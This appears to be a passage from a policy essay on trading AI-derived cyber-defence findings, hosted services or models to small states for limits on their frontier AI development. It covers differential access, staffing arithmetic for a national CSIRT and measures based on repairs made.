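The provider decides which software to search, and this is a problem even for the US government. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt explain that Project Glasswing covers commercial and open-source software but not programs written specially for the government. They want federal agencies to use AI to search that code themselves, because nobody else can fix it. A small state with its own tax software has the same problem, but much less influence over the companies that could help.

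Another objection, which is partly true, is that recipients of findings build no skill. Analysts who handle alerts learn to investigate and repair, but they don't learn how to discover new attacks. A feed of findings would also give a state little of what Dennis and colleagues call technological self-determination, the capacity to develop and regulate technology for itself. However, access to a hosted service doesn't guarantee skill either, because it can weaken staff's skills if they let it do their work.

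Supply can also stop, as members of FIRST learned when sanctions and war led to suspensions. If a producer had a 5% chance of stopping in any year, the chance of ten uninterrupted years would be about 60%. With two independent producers, the chance that at least one would last the decade would be about 84%. Two American companies wouldn't be independent, because the US government could stop both with a single decision.

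### The case for access, and for help in using it

*Asymmetry by Design* defines "differential access" as shaping who gets AI's cyber capabilities so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers. It describes three approaches, which become stricter as the capabilities become more dangerous:

| Approach | Who gets access | Suitable capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Promote access | As many defenders as possible, with incentives for some to adopt the tools | Lower-risk |
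| Manage access | Vetted defenders, with controls on what each can do | Medium-risk |
| Deny by default | A few defenders, under close supervision | Highest-risk |

IAPS argues that developers should help defenders even under the strictest approach. Attackers may steal a model, build their own or use a downloadable one, which would put defenders who were refused similar tools at a disadvantage. This argument also counts against asking states to give up AI, unless what they receive in return keeps pace with the attackers.

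IAPS expects that defenders will usually need to be more mature to get access to more capable models. A small state's CSIRT may be vital to the country but lack the staff or security to qualify. Findings could help such a team before it is ready for access.

One of IAPS's four example schemes is designed for capabilities too dangerous to distribute. The operator of a powerful AI system, perhaps a government, keeps the system to itself but uses it to test other organisations' defences by imitating an attack from a hostile state. The organisations receive only the results. A hosted service like this would give a weak defender findings about its own network, which an ordinary feed can't. It would also give the operator a list of ways into that network. Allies might accept this, but a state that regarded the operator as a rival probably wouldn't.

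Ee and Kraprayoon argue that access to a model is only a start. Restricting a model gives defenders time before attackers get similar tools, but Ee and Kraprayoon think defenders will waste that time unless governments decide which organisations to help first, turn models into tools those organisations can use, and deliver them. Hospitals, utilities and ports, which the two writers call "trailing-edge organizations", often run critical systems but have underinvested in security. Security companies have little incentive to build products for such a small and varied market.

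Ee and Kraprayoon's proposed remedies are expensive and involve many people. One US programme is spending more than $40 million on tools to find and patch flaws in hospital equipment, and one of its teams is building digital copies of hospital systems for testing. Ee and Kraprayoon also want governments to pay for engineers to work inside organisations that can't hire their own, including in allied countries. These engineers could also help recipients of findings, who have to fit outside material into their own systems too.

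Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt add that hospitals and utilities often can't install a patch because their systems have to run around the clock. They want AI systems that use information about the operator's network to recommend other protections. A foreign producer could suggest general workarounds, but it couldn't judge which one a particular hospital could safely use.

CSIS makes the strongest argument for putting AI inside the recipient's defences. It expects attackers to find and exploit flaws faster than people can respond, and recommends AI that watches networks constantly and repairs problems as they appear. A recipient that got AI findings but handled them entirely by hand would still respond slowly. The case for AI-run defence is plausible but rests largely on forecasts, since CSIS acknowledges that the best results so far come from pilots and controlled settings. Google's philanthropic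 arm also funded the CSIS report.

The IAPS works and the Lawfare article share authors, so their agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks. Kraprayoon co-wrote both the memo and the article, and Ee and Kraprayoon describe the 2025 IAPS report as their own.

According to Chatham House, countries that don't lead in AI could align themselves with the United States or China, offering data, energy or preferential treatment in return for access, but this wouldn't guarantee them the best models in a crisis. Chatham House recommends that they negotiate as a group, share threat information and support rapid response teams across borders. A group would have some leverage, because AI companies want governments as customers and don't want a disruption that affects everyone.

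Cooperation could also solve a staffing problem that neither access nor findings would. If ten small states each lent one analyst to a shared centre, it could have just enough staff to keep two people on duty at all times. The centre could check foreign findings once for all ten, but each state would still have to repair its own systems.

### What defenders lack now

GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the difficulties American defenders have in using AI, based on interviews with officials, academics and companies and a meeting of experts held over several days. The difficulties included cost, a shortage of people with AI skills, trouble fitting AI into existing systems, and too little data sharing. The experts pointed out that there are no widely accepted criteria for judging what generative AI can do in attack or defence. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity*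 (2026) also reports a lack of accepted measures and calls for more effective sharing of threat intelligence.

The three kinds of offer would help with different difficulties:

| Difficulty | Findings | Hosted service | Deployable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of running AI | The producer pays | The recipient needs a grant or pays fees | The recipient pays for computers and power |
| Shortage of AI skills | The recipient needs few AI specialists | Staff must learn to use the service | Staff must also run and secure the model |
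| Fitting AI into existing systems | Standard formats help | The service may need access to code and logs | The recipient has to build the connections |
| Lack of accepted tests | The recipient can check samples of findings | It can also set its own test cases | It can test the model as much as it likes |
| Too little threat data | New findings arrive regularly | The provider may add its own data | The model knows nothing about today's attacks unless someone supplies the data |

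The last row shows why even an excellent model doesn't replace a feed of shared indicators. A model can read a ministry's logs, but those logs won't show that a domain registered this morning was used to attack a bank abroad an hour ago.

None of the offers would fix basic neglect. GAO describes a case from February 2026 in which an attacker with little skill used commercial AI services to break into devices that had weak passwords and no second check at login. The attacker used passwords stolen in earlier incidents, so a report about a newly discovered software flaw wouldn't have helped. An alert naming each exposed device might have helped if the owner had then changed the password.

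GAO's policy options include checking the output of AI security tools before and during use, and keeping a fallback, such as simple rules or manual procedures, for when the AI fails. A state that relies on findings from abroad can't inspect the system that produces them, so it has to judge the producer by samples of its work. It also needs a fallback in case the findings stop.

### What each offer is worth in a bargain

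A state will accept an offer only if it is worth more to the state than what it gives up. As of January 2025, Dennis and colleagues counted mainly the United States and China as frontier AI states, with companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates trying to catch up. Most other governments would give up an option they were unlikely to use. Findings might be enough to persuade them, but their promises would do little to slow AI development. A state with a serious AI programme would give up possible economic growth and military power as well as security, and detection rules couldn't make up for those.

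How much a state gives up also depends on the wording of its promise. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals to regulate AI by the amount of computation used in training, with limits ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. Under a high limit, a state could still train useful security models of its own, while under a low one it might have to use models that others had trained. A limit on training alone would still let the state run a downloaded model to sort alerts, and that ability would make an offer of findings more useful and easier to accept.

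The producer also has to consider what it could do if the recipient broke its word:

| Offer | If the recipient resumes frontier development |
|---|---|
| Findings | The producer can stop private findings, but public fixes still reach the recipient |
| Hosted service | The provider can close the account |
| Deployable model | The recipient keeps the model |

A hosted service gives the producer the most control, which helps it enforce the agreement but also makes coercion easier. A model protects the recipient better against a broken promise, but the producer loses most of its influence once it hands the model over. The model would also lose value quickly. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt cite a British government assessment that AI cyber capabilities are doubling every four months. At that rate, a model delivered today would be three doublings behind within a year. The recipient would therefore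 want a promise of newer models, and would again depend on the producer to keep it.

Findings give both sides less to lose, so they are reasonable for a first stage in which a state limits its AI development for a year or two in return for findings, and each side sees whether the other complies. They are a weak basis for asking a state to dismantle a programme permanently.

### An offer to a small state

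Imagine a state of two million people whose national CSIRT has five analysts. The state promises not to train frontier models, and a foreign producer offers these terms, with invented numbers:

| Term | Promise | Is it still output-only? |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery time | 90% of malicious domains arrive within an hour of confirmation, and 90% of urgent alerts within 30 minutes | Yes |
| Precision | At least 99.8% of domains and 80% of alerts are correct | Yes |
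| Sector filtering | Alerts and vulnerability notices cover only government, hospitals, water and power, and 50 products they use | Yes |
| Funded staff | The producer's government pays for four more analysts for five years | Yes, with aid added |
| Feedback channel | The CSIRT can report errors, and the producer replies within two working days | Yes |
| Right to request analysis | The CSIRT can ask about any finding and submit 20 programs a year for inspection | Questions about findings are; inspecting the state's programs is a hosted service |
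| Notice before cutoff | The producer gives 12 months' notice and keeps supplying findings during that time | Yes |

The producer has to promise very high precision for domains. Suppose it sends 500 domains a day and the CSIRT blocks each for 14 days through a resolver that serves the whole government. At 99% precision, five harmless domains would be added to the blocklist every day, and 70 would be blocked at any time. At 99.8%, one would be added every day, and 14 would be blocked at any time.

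The alerts and vulnerability notices would take most of the analysts' time:

| Task | Number a day | Time for each | Hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check alerts | 10 | 30 minutes | 5 |
| Get the owners of affected systems to repair them | 8 | 1 hour | 8 |
| Handle vulnerability notices | 2 | 2 hours | 4 |
| Unblock a harmless domain | 1 | 1 hour | 1 |
| Total | | | 18 |

As in the earlier example, five analysts have about 21 hours a day for this work, so they would have three hours left for everything else. If the precision of alerts fell to 40%, the same eight real problems would come with 12 false alarms. Checking would take 10 hours instead of five, and the team would run out of time. With four more analysts, the team would have about 39 hours a day and could keep someone on duty overnight.

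At $60,000 each, the four analysts would cost $240,000 a year, within the range companies pay for a leading commercial feed. Retaining them may be harder than funding their salaries. Dennis and colleagues cite a report that only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India in 2022 stayed there, and newly trained security analysts might also leave for better-paid jobs. The agreement could include a retention bonus, and the producer could increase the number of alerts only as the new staff became ready to handle them.

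A producer could meet the delivery target by confirming findings slowly, because the time limit starts only when the producer confirms a finding. The agreement should therefore also require the producer to record when its system first flagged the threat, using published hashes like Anthropic's.

Sector filtering requires the state to tell the producer which 50 products it uses. To reveal less, the state could add products it doesn't use to the list. Adding 50 others would about double the number of vulnerability notices the producer sends, but software could delete the unwanted ones before an analyst saw them.

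The right to submit programs would finally get the tax office's software inspected. If the tax office didn't want to send its code abroad, it could search the code with a downloadable model, which would probably miss some flaws but would still be better than no search.

The notice period is useful only if the state prepares to lose the feed. The CSIRT could switch the feed off for one day each year and check that its own rules, a commercial supplier or another state's team could take over. The promise of notice would also need an exemption from future sanctions, like the one suggested after the Huawei case.

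### Counting repairs instead of items

The number of items sent is a poor measure of such an agreement, as the AIS totals showed. Three other measures would show more about protection:

- Systems protected: the number of computers on which a finding led someone to install a fix, close an opening or remove an intruder.
- Hours to action: the time from the producer's first detection to that change, with the producer's and the recipient's shares recorded separately.
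- Missed attacks: the number of serious intrusions that the state learned about in some other way.

Suppose the producer in the example doubles the number of domains it sends in the second year, while the four new analysts finish their training:

| Measure | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Items sent | 187,000 | 369,000 |
| Correct alerts | 2,920 | 2,920 |
| Computers repaired within three days of an alert | 1,460 | 2,336 |
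| Time by which 90% of repairs were complete | 30 days | 8 days |
| Serious intrusions that the producer missed | 12 | 12 |

The number of items nearly doubled, but the extra domains did not reduce missed intrusions. Repairs improved, most likely because of the new analysts. A government that looked only at the first row might mistakenly pay for more domains instead of more analysts.

The state can count missed attacks only if victims report them. CSIS recommends that the United States set up a better system for tracking breaches, partly because the data show how well defences are working. A small state would need a simpler version in place before the findings began to arrive, so that it could compare breaches with those from an earlier year.

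Comparing one year with the next still can't prove that the findings caused an improvement, because attackers and software change too. To test this, the state could choose 15 of its 30 hospitals at random to receive alerts six months before the others. Serious intrusions would probably be too rare for a useful comparison, since two in one group and four in the other could easily be chance. Repair times would be more informative, because each hospital would have many exposed devices to fix, and the state could scan all 30 hospitals to see when they fixed them.

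Both sides would have reasons to make the results look good. The producer would want to show it had kept its promise, and the CSIRT would want to keep its funded staff. A third party could check whether a random sample of the computers the CSIRT had listed as repaired were still vulnerable.
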